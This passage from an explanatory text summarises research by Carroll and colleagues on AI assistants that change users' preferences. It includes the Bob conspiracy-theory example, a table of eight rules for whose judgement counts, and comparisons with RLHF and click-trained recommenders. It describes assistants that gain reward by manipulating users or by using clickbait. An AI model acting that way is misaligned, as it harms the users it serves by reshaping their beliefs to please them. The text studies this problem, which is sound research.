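so the action can change the user's state as well as the situation. Two states of the same person may judge one action differently.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now values being shown them at −100. Once they have turned him into a believer, he values them at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for n rounds brings a total of

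−100 + 100(n − 1)

This is positive from the third round on, so an assistant that maximises satisfaction as Bob feels it at each moment will convert him, and his later reactions will all be favourable. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will always change the user if the user's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it.

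Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait pleases users at once but erodes their trust later, so a system will choose it unless it plans far enough ahead to account for the lost trust. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to 10 rounds, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer planning made manipulation worse.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

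| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | The assistant gains by making users easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | The same, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The user's at the start | The assistant holds users to wishes they might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | That of the person the user would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't aim for anything better than that |
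| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, as long as the assistant doesn't alter how the user develops | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The user's reaction to the next step only | The assistant uses tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one state the developer considers correct | The developer decides what people ought to want |
| Unambiguous benefit | That of every state the user could reach | Often only inaction passes |

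Much of the training in this field resembles the first two rules. Video recommenders that learn from clicks follow the real-time rule. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A stored preference such as "formal in every email" works more like the initial rule, since it applies an earlier preference to every new request.

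The initial rule can seem the safest because it gives the assistant no direct reason to change anyone's mind, but it can harm a user whose first wish was mistaken. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that followed his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was unhappy. Updating the record of a user's wishes doesn't always help either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer first asks what he wants, he will ask for more of them, and he will give the same answer each time the developer asks again.

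No choice between the earlier and later user is neutral, because each approves a different change. Bob's two states agree on nothing, so any rule that picks an action favours one of them, and we can't determine mathematically which one it should favour. If the same numbers described a student who dislikes classical music until a teacher makes them listen to it, many people would side with the later self. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since it favours the person the user would have been without the assistant.

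*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals also change over months as they grow older or their circumstances change, which training on fixed preferences can't accommodate. To separate these changes from the assistant's influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the user's development with what would have happened if the assistant had always done nothing. This comparison provides a control group in theory, but in practice a person without this assistant might use another one, ask a friend or give up on the task, and a developer has to decide which of these counts as "nothing".

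The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each rule can fail, not that it usually does. The last rule also permits more in daily use than it does in Bob's case. A user who once wanted to learn but now wants only to press "send" would have wanted the right date in the email to Dr Lee at either time, so the assistant can correct it. The earlier and later user would disagree about whether the assistant should write the whole email unasked. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing without a theory of which wishes should take priority.
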